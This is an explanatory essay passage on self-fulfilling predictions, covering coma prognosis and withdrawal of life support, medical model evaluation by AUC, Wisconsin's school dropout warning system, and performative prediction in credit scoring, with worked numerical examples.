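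Another approach is to follow patients whose life support continues. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, did this at eight German hospitals with 101 patients who were still comatose after three days. A year later, 33 had a good outcome. None of those 33 had shown two or more of the recognised bad signs in the first 14 days. But with at most 33 recovered patients to check, the signs could be wrong for around one in ten patients who recover and still have produced no errors in this study by chance.

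Goetze and colleagues excluded patients whose doctors withdrew life support in the first four weeks, so the 33 percent recovery rate does not apply to them. Test results for 39 of these excluded patients were as bad as those of included patients who did poorly, or worse. This suggests that most of the 39 would not have recovered, though it relies on the same tests whose accuracy is in question.

The best evidence comes from places where doctors do not withdraw life support. Nolan and colleagues cite a South Korean study from such a setting that tested the European method of prognosis and found no false predictions of a poor outcome, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0 to 3.4 percent. Even this evidence has a weakness, because doctors who expect a patient to do badly may treat that patient less intensively without withdrawing support, as Elmer and colleagues point out.

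These studies suggest that predictions are rarely wrong when doctors wait and find several bad signs. Decisions made sooner or on weaker evidence are probably more dangerous. In Pittsburgh, a quarter of the withdrawals for poor neurological prognosis came within 37 hours of the arrest, yet a quarter of the patients who recovered took more than 91 hours to wake. Benghanem and colleagues note that some patients have woken after 12 to 25 days.

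### What the European guidelines ask of doctors

The 2025 guidelines tell doctors to wait at least 72 hours after the heart restarts before reaching a conclusion, and first to rule out lingering sedation and other causes of unresponsiveness. A poor outcome is then likely if the patient has at least two of these six signs:

- no pupil or corneal reflexes
- no response in the brain's cortex to electrical stimulation of a nerve in the arm
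- brain activity that is almost flat, or flat between short bursts
- a high blood level of an enzyme that injured nerve cells release
- continuous muscle jerks within the first 72 hours
- extensive damage on a brain scan

The rule of two signs dates from 2021. Resuscitation Council UK gives British doctors the same advice.

The German study illustrates the value of waiting. Among patients who later recovered, 5 of 29 lacked pupil and corneal reflexes at their last test in the first week. When Goetze and colleagues used the last test within 14 days instead, 1 of 33 lacked them.

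Requiring two signs helps most when the tests fail for different reasons. Suppose that each of two tests wrongly predicts a poor outcome for 5 percent of the patients who would recover. If the errors are independent, both tests are wrong for 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of those patients, or one in 400. If a lingering sedative causes all the errors in both tests, both are wrong for 5 percent, and the second test adds nothing. Sedatives can disturb both reflexes and brain recordings, so under the guidelines, doctors should rule them out first. Ordinary practice can also be less accurate than expert practice. In a trial with 845 patients, staff at the participating hospitals found the "highly malignant" patterns of brain activity in 7 percent of those who did not have a poor outcome.

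These rules are mitigation because they reduce the number of patients who die because of a wrong prognosis. They leave in place the link between a poor prognosis and withdrawing treatment, which few people would want to break entirely. Many patients would refuse years of unconsciousness, and continued treatment burdens them, their families and the hospital. Elmer and colleagues accept that relatives can legitimately choose to withdraw treatment even when recovery is possible.

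The guidelines therefore ask doctors to keep the assessment of the brain separate from the discussion about withdrawal, which should also cover the patient's age, other illnesses and wishes. What counts as recovery also depends on those wishes. Elmer and colleagues counted patients who were conscious but dependent on others as recovered, partly because most patients improve further after leaving hospital. In a 2020 review that Nolan and colleagues cite, 90 of 94 studies counted being conscious but dependent as a poor outcome.

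### How a true prediction hides a mistake

King and Mertens, in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, break a self-fulfilling prediction into four elements: someone finds the prediction credible, someone uses it, the outcome is sensitive to that use, and the predicted outcome comes about as a result. In one of their examples, a coma prognosis, the doctors trust the tests and withdraw life support, and the patient dies because he depended on it.

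The definition covers both a patient who would have recovered and one who would have died later anyway, since withdrawing treatment causes the death in both cases. King and Mertens call the prediction transformative in the first case and operative in the second. The difference matters greatly to the patient, but doctors cannot observe it because it depends on what would have happened if treatment had continued.

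King and Mertens explain the resulting loss of information with an imaginary police force. Two captains receive daily predictions of where crime will be high, but a software bug has made the predictions random. One captain sends extra officers to the predicted places, where they record more crime because more of them are there to see it, so after a month the predictions look good. The other captain uses the predictions only to share out the difficult patrols fairly, without changing how many officers go anywhere. She notices that the predictions fail and looks for the fault. The first captain gets no such warning, a situation King and Mertens call "errors without error signals".

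This makes it difficult to hold anyone responsible. The data scientists can say they only predicted crime, and the captain can say she only responded to their predictions. Neither meant to raise the recorded crime rate. Usually nobody asks who is responsible, because the outcome matched the forecast. Checking past predictions against the records makes matters worse in this case, because the match reassures even a conscientious manager. King and Mertens add that companies increase the risk when they separate the analysts who make predictions from the managers who use them.

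Withdrawal of life support differs in that everyone involved knows the patient will die as a result, so the doctors and family can answer for the decision. But they do not learn whether the prognosis behind it was correct. Nearly all the mistakes doctors discover are ones where they were too hopeful, continued treatment, and later saw that the patient had not woken. They see nothing wrong when they withdraw treatment because they were too pessimistic. Doctors who learn from experience will therefore tend to become more pessimistic than the facts justify.

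The error can spread through what King and Mertens call a credibility feedback loop, in which doctors trust a test more after each death, although these deaths provide no evidence about its quality. It can also spread through what they call an outcome feedback loop, in which researchers use the deaths as data for a new predictive model, which then recommends withdrawing treatment from similar patients.

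### Radiotherapy for the wrong patients

Hospitals often judge a predictive model by its discrimination, which is how well it ranks patients by risk. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC). For a model that predicts survival, this is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor scores higher than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can harm patients while its AUC stays the same or rises.

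In one hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer but wants to use it less because of its side effects. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital decides to treat only patients with slow-growing ones. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are those who benefit more from it.

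To see what happens to the AUC, suppose that there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour, and that radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours but raises six-month survival with fast-growing ones from 30 to 50 percent.

| Who receives radiotherapy | Survival, slow-growing | Survival, fast-growing | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Slow-growing only | 70% | 30% | 0.70 |
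| No one | 70% | 30% | 0.70 |
| Fast-growing only | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |

When the hospital stops treating fast-growing tumours, 20 more patients die within six months. The gap between the two groups widens from 20 to 40 points, which makes survivors easier to tell apart from the rest, and the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model was working better.

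van Amsterdam and colleagues define a model as self-fulfilling if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as it was before. They define it as harmful to a group if that group's outcomes are worse under the new treatment policy than under the old one. In symbols, where Y = 1 means survival, x is the type of tumour, and the subscripts 0 and f stand for the old policy and the policy based on the model, a model is both harmful and self-fulfilling when

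AUC(f) ≥ AUC(0) and P_f(Y = 1 | x) < P_0(Y = 1 | x) for some group x.

Their use of "self-fulfilling" is unusual, because the individual forecasts need not come true. The model forecast 50 percent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but 30 percent survived. The outcomes under the new policy confirm the model's ranking of the two groups.

The proof covers a simple setting with two groups of patients, where doctors previously treated everyone or no one and the model now leads them to treat only one group. Only one group's outcomes can change. If doctors used to treat everyone and now treat only the patients with the better forecast, a rise in the AUC must come from worse outcomes among the patients they stopped treating. If they used to treat no one, the same rise means the newly treated patients are doing better. A hospital therefore has to know its earlier policy to tell whether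 a higher AUC reflects harm or benefit.

A model's AUC can also fall because using it helps patients. Suppose the hospital had treated no one, then began using the model to find and treat fast-growing tumours. Survival in that group would rise from 30 to 50 percent, and the AUC would fall from 0.70 to 0.60. If the hospital then withdrew the model because its accuracy had fallen, 20 more people would die within six months.

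The result does not depend on how accurate the model was before the hospital used it, so validating the model carefully on past records does not prevent harm. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful self-fulfilling models without assuming unusually large treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. The simulations do not show how common such models are in hospitals. In small cell lung cancer, doctors use prognostic scores to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. This is the closest real practice the researchers mention, but they do not show that these scores have harmed anyone.

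A different test is whether the model is calibrated, meaning, for example, that half of the patients given a 50 percent chance of survival do survive. The model in the radiotherapy example would have failed this test, because only 30 percent of the patients with fast-growing tumours survived. It would also have failed if survival had been better than predicted, so the test detects a change without showing whether the change was good.

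van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model calibrated on past data stays calibrated after deployment only if, for each group, either the treatment did not change or the change made no difference to the outcome. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. This is slightly too strong, because it considers only the outcome that the model predicts. If the hospital had moved from treating everyone to treating only fast-growing tumours, survival would have stayed at 70 and 50 percent and the model would have remained calibrated. Yet half the patients would have escaped the side effects of a treatment that did nothing for them.

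A model can also stay calibrated because it repeats an old mistake, like the invented risk score of 45 percent for a defendant whom courts had always imprisoned. If doctors have always withdrawn life support after a certain test result, a model trained on their records will predict death for patients with that result, and its predictions will stay correct as long as doctors follow them.

### Asthma and pneumonia

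In the best-known case of a misleading medical model, past treatment made high-risk patients look low-risk. In the 1990s, American researchers trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One model learned from the records that patients with asthma were less likely to die. Rich Caruana and colleagues explained in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that hospitals knew asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. This care reduced their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients.

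The doctors' original fear was self-defeating, since it led to treatment that prevented the deaths they feared. The model's prediction of low risk would also have been self-defeating, because a hospital that trusted it would have sent patients with asthma home, and more of them would have died. The records of those deaths would eventually have revealed the error, whereas a mistaken withdrawal of life support doesn't show up in the records.

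The researchers noticed the problem before any hospital used the model because they could read its rules. A neural network trained on the same data was more accurate, but they decided against using it on patients because it might have learned the same pattern and others that nobody knew about. A doctor who sees that asthma lowers the readable model's score can delete that part of it, but the records still don't show how many patients with asthma would die at home. She would have to get that risk from medical knowledge or another study.

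### Remedies and who pays for them

Researchers studying a new test can hide its results from the patient's doctors so that the results don't influence treatment, as they have done with blood tests for brain injury. Nolan and colleagues explain that this is harder with other tests, because doctors cannot avoid seeing a patient's reflexes, and hiding a brain recording or scan would be unethical when it might reveal treatable seizures or swelling. Hiding results can also harm the patients in the study, since their doctors lack information that might have helped them. It also removes only part of the bias. If the hidden blood test tends to give the same prognosis as the reflexes, and doctors withdraw life support because of the reflexes, the blood test will still look more accurate than it is.

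A second remedy applies to models that developers update regularly. Suppose a model identifies patients with a 40 percent risk of a complication, and treatment reduces their risk to 10 percent. If developers retrain the model on the new records, it will rate these patients at 10 percent. Doctors who treat only patients above 20 percent will then stop treating them, and the patients' risk will return to 40 percent.

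Sami Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues proposed a way to prevent this in *Optimal sizing of a holdout set for safe predictive model updating* (2022). The hospital withholds the scores for a randomly chosen group, and the developers retrain the model on that group alone. The group must be large enough to produce a good model but no larger than necessary, because its members do not benefit from the scores. If n of N patients are in the group, the total cost is

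k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n),

where k₁ is the average cost to a patient in the group and k₂(n) is the average cost to everyone else, which falls as n grows and the model improves.

For example, suppose a hospital has 100,000 patients, going without a score adds a 1 in 100 chance of a complication, and errors in a model trained on the n people without scores add a 10/n chance for everyone else. Withholding scores from 2,000 people then leads to 20 additional complications among them and 490 among the others. Withholding them from 10,000 leads to 100 and 90, the lowest possible total, and from 50,000 to 500 and 10. Even with 10,000, the added risk is ten times as high for patients without scores as for the rest. A hospital that uses this method is asking a minority of patients to accept a worse chance for the benefit of the others, and it should have to justify this to them.

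Withholding a model's scores from doctors would do little for comatose patients. It shows what happens when doctors decide without the model, but those doctors still withdraw life support, so the records of patients whose scores were withheld would contain the same hidden mistakes.

van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that predict the outcome under each treatment, which is also what explainability-in-context requires of criminal risk scores. In the radiotherapy example, the hospital would have seen 70 percent survival with or without treatment for slow-growing tumours, and 50 or 30 percent for fast-growing ones. It would hardly have chosen to treat the wrong group. As with risk scores, developers need either randomised trials or very complete records to make such predictions. Trials put the burden on their participants and on whoever funds them. Relying on records is cheaper, but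 future patients bear the cost if the records leave something out.

The most direct remedy is to judge a model by what happens to patients. The best method, according to van Amsterdam and colleagues, is a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' average outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. In the radiotherapy example, the trial would show six-month survival of 50 percent with the model and 60 percent without it, regardless of the AUC. Some patients in the trial would die because of the model, but far fewer than if every hospital had adopted it. Comparing outcomes before and after a hospital introduces a model costs less, but other changes at the hospital can distort the result.

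Regulators have not yet made this the standard. Van Amsterdam and colleagues find that the US Food and Drug Administration's monitoring plans seem to centre on predictive performance, and that the European Medicines Agency's paper on AI in medicines recommends monitoring only that. Such rules save developers and hospitals the expense of a trial but leave patients at risk of being harmed by a model with a good AUC.

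A trial of this kind could also help with comatose patients. Hospitals could be randomly assigned to wait either three days or longer before withdrawing life support, and researchers could compare how many patients recovered under each rule. They would not need to know which patients in the three-day group would have woken later. However, some patients in the other group would spend additional days or weeks on life support without recovering, and some of them would not have wanted it.

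Telling doctors that their prognoses may be self-fulfilling is the easiest response and probably the weakest. King and Mertens hope that greater awareness will gradually improve accountability, but Elmer and colleagues cite research showing that warnings about bias do little to change people's decisions. A warning also gives a doctor nothing to act on. She learns that some patients like hers might have recovered, but not how many or which ones, because the records contain only the deaths.

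Elmer and colleagues suggest that expert panels could supply some of the missing information, using the most optimistic and most pessimistic estimates as the ends of a plausible range. The panel reviews took more than 1,000 hours of specialists' time, and in 48 percent of cases the specialists on a panel disagreed about whether the chance of recovery was at least 1 percent. A family shown such a range before deciding would at least know how uncertain the prognosis was.

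## School warnings that are meant to prove themselves wrong

Schools that use early-warning systems hope to prevent pupils from dropping out, much as doctors prevented deaths by sending pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care. The systems use records such as absences, test scores and suspensions to estimate which pupils are likely to leave without graduating, so that staff can help them in time. A successful warning helps prevent the outcome it predicts, so a school that removed the warning's influence on the pupil's future would have no reason to issue it.

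### Wisconsin's warning system

Wisconsin introduced its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. The state's education department scored each middle-school pupil from 0 to 100 on their chance of finishing high school on time. It calculated the score from more than 40 facts, including attendance, discipline, family income and race. Staff who logged on saw the score and a label of high, moderate or low risk. High-school counsellors mainly used the labels to decide which new ninth-graders to look at first. PBS Wisconsin reported that the department's stated purpose was to predict the future "in order to change course in the present".

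Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) write in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* that a high-risk label ought to be a "self-negating prophecy", meaning that giving it to a pupil should make that pupil more likely to graduate. They tested whether the labels had this effect, using records for about 215,000 pupils who received scores in eighth grade and had since graduated or failed to.

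Their method resembles the comparison at the cutoff in Virginia's courts. The department added a margin of error, about 3 points for most pupils, to each score, and applied the high-risk label if the total was below 78.5. A pupil with a score of 75.4 was therefore at high risk and one with 75.6 at moderate risk, although the two hardly differed. The effect of the label at the threshold is

τ = E[Y(high) − Y(moderate) | u = 78.5],

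where u is the score plus its margin, and Y is 1 if the pupil would graduate on time with that label and 0 if not. Perdomo and colleagues estimated τ from the 1,888 pupils within one point of the threshold, in districts that logged on at least once a year. The high-risk label raised on-time graduation by 4.8 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2.0 to 11.6. Moving from low to moderate risk raised it by 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1.

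A gain of 5 points would be large, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The state has about 65,000 pupils in each grade and labelled 11 percent of them high-risk. If the graduation rate of that group rose by 4.8 points, about 340 more pupils would graduate each year, but the interval runs from about 140 fewer to 830 more. When Perdomo and colleagues included pupils within two points of the threshold, the estimate fell to 2.4 points. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where one of the researchers works, states in its summary of the study, *Social Prediction*, that the system "showed no effect", but the data show only that any effect was too uncertain to establish.

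Staff could see the scores of pupils on both sides of the threshold, so the comparison also misses any benefit that both groups received. It doesn't measure the system's effect on a pupil with a score of 30 either.

Perdomo and colleagues therefore tried a second test. If the warnings changed what happened to pupils, adding the warnings to the pupils' records should improve predictions of graduation. The AUC was almost the same with the warnings (0.863) as without them (0.862). This test is weak, however, because the department calculated the warnings from those records, so pupils with the same records could get different warnings only through small changes in the model from year to year.

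### Accurate warnings and unhelped pupils

The scores sorted pupils well, with an AUC of 0.80. Nearly 97 percent of pupils at low risk graduated on time, compared with 83 percent at moderate risk and just under 70 percent at high risk. But the warnings are meant to help at-risk pupils graduate, so accurate scores may also mean that the warnings did not help enough of them.

Suppose a school flags 100 of its 1,000 pupils. Without help, 60 of the flagged pupils and 855 of the others graduate, and the AUC of the flag is 0.70. If the school helps the flagged pupils and 20 more of them graduate, the AUC falls to 0.61, just as a hospital's can fall when a model helps patients. If the AUC stays at about 0.70 year after year, the school may have helped nobody, or only a few pupils. Five more graduates would lower the AUC only to 0.68, a change few schools would notice. Like a hospital, the school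 has to look at outcomes to tell whether it helped.

The rate of false alarms also doesn't show whether the warnings helped. The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), an article by two Wisconsin pupils for a technology news site, reports that the predictions were wrong nearly three-quarters of the time. This presumably refers to pupils labelled high risk, most of whom graduated on time. Some of them may have graduated because the warning brought them help, and others would have graduated anyway, but both groups count as false alarms.

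The scores were also too pessimistic. White pupils with scores around 35 graduated about 80 percent of the time. Help given in response to the predictions could cause some of this gap, but no plausible effect of a label explains 45 points, so most of the gap must be error in the model. The error was also larger for White pupils. Non-White pupils who graduated at the same 80 percent rate had scores near 60, so a school that started with the lowest scores would have reached the White pupils first, although both groups were equally likely to drop out.

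### Whether schools need individual scores

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether a school system needs a score for each pupil. They trained one model on all their data and a second only on facts about schools, districts and neighbourhoods, such as class averages, spending and local incomes. They tested both on about 40,000 other pupils. Of the 11 percent whom the full model ranked lowest, 61 percent graduated on time, compared with 68 percent of the 11 percent whom the second model ranked lowest.

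If help adds 5 percentage points to any pupil's chance of graduating, it produces as many extra graduates in either group. This assumes that the benefit doesn't depend on a pupil's risk. If tutoring helped the highest-risk pupils most, the individual scores would be more useful than they are under this assumption. Perdomo and colleagues think it at least as plausible that tutoring helps lower-risk pupils more, because the pupils chosen by the second model had better attendance and test scores and so were closer to graduating.

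Using only local data misses struggling pupils in successful districts. Perdomo and colleagues reply that these schools have fewer pupils in difficulty and more staff time for each. Wisconsin is also highly segregated by income, and five of its more than 500 high schools account for 10 percent of its dropouts. The researchers caution against applying the result to a place like New York City.

### Warnings without effective help

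A warning can prove itself wrong only if someone responds to it with help that works. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction advised schools to attend to high-risk pupils first, and gave the example of an attendance programme for a flagged pupil who had missed a lot of school. But according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department never prescribed what schools should do about the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what they did. The weak result in Wisconsin could therefore mean that schools did little, or that they did a lot that didn't help.

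In *Getting students on track for graduation*, Faria, Sorensen and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 73 high schools in the Midwest either to adopt an early-warning system or to carry on as before. After a year, 10 percent of pupils in the first group were chronically absent, compared with 14 percent in the second, and 21 percent had failed a course, compared with 26 percent. The share who had earned too few credits to graduate on time was 14 percent in both groups. The improvements are hard to explain, because most schools assigned the system carried out little of the programme and they offered no more kinds of help than the other schools. Faria and colleagues do not claim to know how the improvements came about.

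A trial in Guatemala separated the warning from the advice on how to respond. The trial, reported in *Scalable Early Warning Systems for School Dropout Prevention* (Haimovich, Vazquez and Adelman, 2021), divided about 4,000 primary schools into four groups. The first group received nothing. In the second, principals and sixth-grade teachers had a half-day of training in ways to keep children in school, such as explaining how education raises earnings and helping families apply for scholarships. The third group received the training and a list of the pupils most at risk of dropping out, and the fourth received both plus reminders.

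The programme cut dropout between primary and secondary school by 1.3 percentage points and cost less than three dollars per pupil. Dropout fell by 1.1 to 1.5 points in each of the three treated groups, so adding the list made no detectable difference. Teachers' existing knowledge of who would leave does not explain this. When the government had earlier required schools to report pupils at risk, they named fewer than 5 percent of the pupils who later dropped out, although reporting a pupil also meant extra paperwork. After the programme, principals in all three groups believed more strongly that they could change what happened to their pupils. Some schools never took part and some in the untreated group received the materials, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit from the list.

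More intensive help does not guarantee success either. In *Unpacking Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in a Large-Scale Dropout-Prevention Experiment*, Dee, Gibbs and colleagues (2026) followed 2,528 ninth-graders in two poor urban districts. All had at least two of six risk factors, such as frequent absence or failed courses. Some were randomly offered a full-time case manager, tutoring, support for their families and help finding work. Because pupils in both groups met the same criteria, the trial tested the help and not the warning.

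Overall, the offer did not raise graduation, and the results rule out a gain of more than 2.5 percentage points. Only about a third of the pupils offered a place enrolled, so graduation among those who took part could still have risen by up to about 7 points. In one district, the offer lowered graduation by 8.8 points for pupils who entered in 2018. For those who entered in 2017, graduation was 5.7 points higher with the offer, though that difference could be chance. The 2017 group started the programme as soon as ninth grade began and received more tutoring. Dee and colleagues can only speculate about what harmed the 2018 group. One possibility they raise is that some pupils lost access to other support without really taking up the programme.

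### What a label does to expectations

A warning may also become self-fulfilling, because a teacher who reads that a pupil is likely to drop out may expect less of him, call on him less and give him easier work.

Mia Townsend and Maurice Newton, who wrote The Markup's article, were Black pupils at a high school near Milwaukee and learned of the system from a reporter. Newton thought the words "high risk" would discourage pupils who were already struggling. Townsend recalled a counsellor who declined to recommend her for advanced courses after a year of uneven grades. She enrolled after Newton and her parents encouraged her, and enjoyed the courses. Her account doesn't connect the counsellor's advice with a score, but it shows how an adult's low expectations can close off an opportunity. The Markup's earlier investigation concluded only that the predictions "may be" worsening how staff saw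 pupils of colour.

Psychologists have measured such effects since 1968, when Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson picked pupils at random and told teachers that these pupils had unusual potential. By the end of the year, the pupils' test scores had risen more than their classmates'. Later estimates of the effect range from 0.11 to 0.70 standard deviations, according to FORRT's research summary *Pygmalion Effect*. Lee Jussim's *Teacher Expectations* reviews studies of ordinary classrooms and finds that most effects lie between 0.10 and 0.20, measured as correlations or similar coefficients. With effects of that size, if a flag lowered a teacher's expectations of a pupil by half a standard deviation, the pupil's achievement would fall by 0.05 to 0.10 standard deviations, or 5 to 10 points on a test with a standard deviation of 100.

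Even these estimates may be too high. Teachers often expect little of pupils who are already doing badly, and Learning and the Brain's *The Pygmalion Effect* cites a review in which 40 percent of the studies of academic outcomes did not account for pupils' earlier achievement. Jussim also finds it unclear whether teachers' expectations help pupils more often than they harm them. But expectations can do serious harm in some classrooms even if their average effect is small. *The powerful impact of teacher expectations* (Rubie-Davies and Hattie, 2025) reports a difference of 0.92 standard deviations between the effects of teachers who readily believed stereotypes about pupils and those of teachers who did not. This figure rests on little research, because Rubie-Davies and Hattie found only three researchers who had systematically studied such differences between teachers.

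The Wisconsin estimate of 4.8 points includes any harm from lower expectations. The label might have added 4.8 points through extra help and had no other effect, or it might have added 6.8 points through extra help and taken away 2 through lower expectations. To separate these effects, researchers would have to vary the help and the label independently.

### Keeping the help without the label

A school could help flagged pupils while restricting who sees the flag. A counsellor might arrange tutoring for a pupil without telling her teachers that a model predicts she will drop out. This would protect her from the teachers' lower expectations, though not from the counsellor's. It would not work if the teachers had to provide the help. None of the trials above tested this approach.

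Where teachers do need to know, the school can tell them what has gone wrong and leave out the overall risk level. In experiments with diagnostic labels, adults judged a child most harshly when they had the label and no other information. According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, staff could already see separate risk levels for attendance, behaviour, changes of school and test results. A teacher can act on "she missed 22 days last year" more easily than on "high risk", which mostly invites a judgement about the pupil. Schools can also train teachers to expect more of their pupils. Programmes that did this raised achievement by about 0.3 standard deviations on average, although there have been few of them.

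A trial listed in the AEA RCT Registry (2026) may soon provide better evidence on how information about pupils affects teachers. Teachers grade the same piece of work twice, first after reading a pupil's absences, past grades and rank for disruptiveness, and again after learning the pupil's academic standing. The trial has no results yet.

Another option is to direct help to schools, as Perdomo and colleagues suggest. Smaller classes and better buildings do not require anyone to label a child. Townsend likewise wrote that the state should use its predictions to improve schools in "higher-risk" areas, like the ones she had attended in Milwaukee. But a school can also acquire a reputation, and teachers may expect less of everyone in it.

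It is harder to decide whether to tell pupils their own scores. Keeping the scores secret spares them the discouragement Newton described, but it prevents them and their parents from correcting a mistake or asking for the help the score is supposed to bring. The Boston College dissertation *Quantifying the Effects of the 'At-Risk' Label* found no evidence that fear of confirming a stereotype lowered pupils' later performance, though its author thought the experiment might have been unable to detect such an effect. Pupils would at least have a reason to want their scores if a definite offer of tutoring came with them.

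Wisconsin removed the labels and the warnings together when its Department of Public Instruction paused the system in October 2023. The department told districts to rely on local data while it explored tools that better met the needs of staff and pupils. On-time graduation then reached a record 92 percent in 2024–25, according to the department's *New, certified student data available on DPI's WISEdash Public Portal*. Most of those graduates were in eighth grade in 2020–21, when the state was still issuing scores, so the record does not show that the warnings were useless.

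## Scores for borrowers and job seekers

When a forecast is unfavorable, schools offer extra help, but lenders usually charge a higher interest rate. On a five-year loan of $10,000, raising the rate from 8 to 20 percent increases the monthly payment from about $203 to $265. Some borrowers who could have managed the lower payment will miss the higher one, and their defaults will make the lender's forecast look right. Fybish and Susnjak call this "a classic self-fulfilling prophecy", but they do not measure how often it happens.

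A higher rate can also change who borrows. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) simulates a market where higher rates drive away mainly safer borrowers. Suppose 50 borrowers each have a 10 percent chance of default and 50 have a 30 percent chance. If half of the safer group goes elsewhere, the average chance of default rises from 20 to 23 percent, although nobody has become more likely to default.

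Borrowers may also change their payment habits to get a better score. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) considers this harder to fix than the interest rate's effect on default. A lender could handle that effect by predicting default separately for each rate, much as a court could make a separate prediction for each sentence.

### A model that changes its own data

Developers of machine-learning models usually assume that the model will not affect the cases it has to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, with Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic, dropped this assumption in the 2020 paper that introduced performative prediction to machine learning. They write D(θ) for the distribution of cases that arises once people use model θ, and ℓ(z; θ) for the loss, which is the penalty for the model's error on a case z. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the cases that it helps to produce:

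PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

The model appears twice in this formula because it makes the predictions and shapes the data. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss on the data it produced, so that retraining on those data would give the same model. People react to a model's scores, not its internal parameters, so *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) restates the framework to make the data depend on the predictions.

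For example, suppose a lender gives the same score p to a group of similar borrowers. A higher score means a higher interest rate, and the borrowers default with probability

q(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p.

If the lender gives borrowers a score of 0, they get the lowest interest rate and 20 percent default. If it gives them a score of 1, they get the highest rate and 80 percent default. Suppose the lender starts with a score of 0.2. Then 32 percent default, so it raises the score to 0.32. At that score 39 percent default, and it raises the score again. The distance from 0.5 shrinks by two-fifths each time, so the score settles at 0.5, where half of the borrowers default. Each correction is ordinary good practice, but together they raise the default rate from 32 to 50 percent.

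In the 2020 paper, the condition for retraining to converge is

ε < γ/β,

where ε is the most that the data can shift when the model changes by one unit, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. With squared error, γ and β both equal 2, so ε must be less than 1. In the loan example it is 0.6.

### Why accuracy is not mitigation

A stable score is not necessarily a good one, even by the lender's own measure. The expected squared error of a score has two parts:

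(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first is the squared gap between the score and the default rate. The second is the uncertainty that remains even when the lender knows the default rate, and it is largest when half the borrowers default.

| Score | Default rate | Squared gap | Remaining uncertainty | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 32% | 0.014 | 0.218 | 0.232 |
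| 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 68% | 0.014 | 0.218 | 0.232 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The stable score of 0.5 has the highest expected loss of any score. The 2020 paper gives conditions under which a stable model has nearly the lowest loss, but this guarantee weakens as the performative effect grows. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) cites a later proof that a stable model can be arbitrarily worse than an optimal one.

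Minimising performative risk does not protect the borrowers either. Scores of 0 and 1 both have a loss of 0.20, so a lender that cares only about squared error has no reason to prefer a default rate of 20 percent to one of 80 percent. A small difference between groups can decide which rate a group gets. If every default rate in the table were two points higher, a score of 1 would have the lowest loss, and 82 percent would default. With rates two points lower, the lender would choose a score of 0, and 18 percent would default.

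The loan example is a special case of a model studied by Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025) in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*. They compared a forecaster who minimises performative risk with a naive one who predicts the last observed rate. When predictions are self-fulfilling, minimising performative risk pushes outcomes towards the extremes, because extreme outcomes are easier to predict. If the slope of q is one-half or more, the score that minimises performative risk is 0 or 1.

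The distortion also occurs when the effect is weaker. Suppose q(p) = 0.28 + 0.3p for one group and 0.42 + 0.3p for another, and their default rates start at 40 and 60 percent. The naive forecaster predicts 40 and 60 percent, which is correct and leaves the rates unchanged. The forecaster who minimises performative risk predicts 32.5 and 67.5 percent, which moves the rates to about 38 and 62 percent. This helps the safer group and harms the riskier one, although the forecaster intended neither. However, Tsoy and colleagues find that when predictions are self-defeating, the naive forecaster has the larger effect on outcomes.

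Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide a new model's error into learning and steering, which shows where the improvement comes from. Suppose the lender replaces the score of 0.5 with a score of 0. Among the borrowers as they were, half of whom defaulted, the expected loss rises from 0.25 to 0.5, so the new score describes them less accurately. The lower interest rate then changes what borrowers do, which reduces the loss by 0.3, to 0.2. All of the improvement therefore comes from steering. Replacing 0.5 with 1 gives the same figures, but the lender then steers borrowers into default.

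The 2020 framework also leaves out the case where nobody uses a model. As *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out, it therefore cannot define the effect of introducing one. If the lender had charged everyone a standard interest rate and 35 percent had defaulted, the stable score would cause 15 additional defaults per hundred borrowers. Its performative risk would be the same whether 35 or 65 percent of borrowers defaulted without scores.

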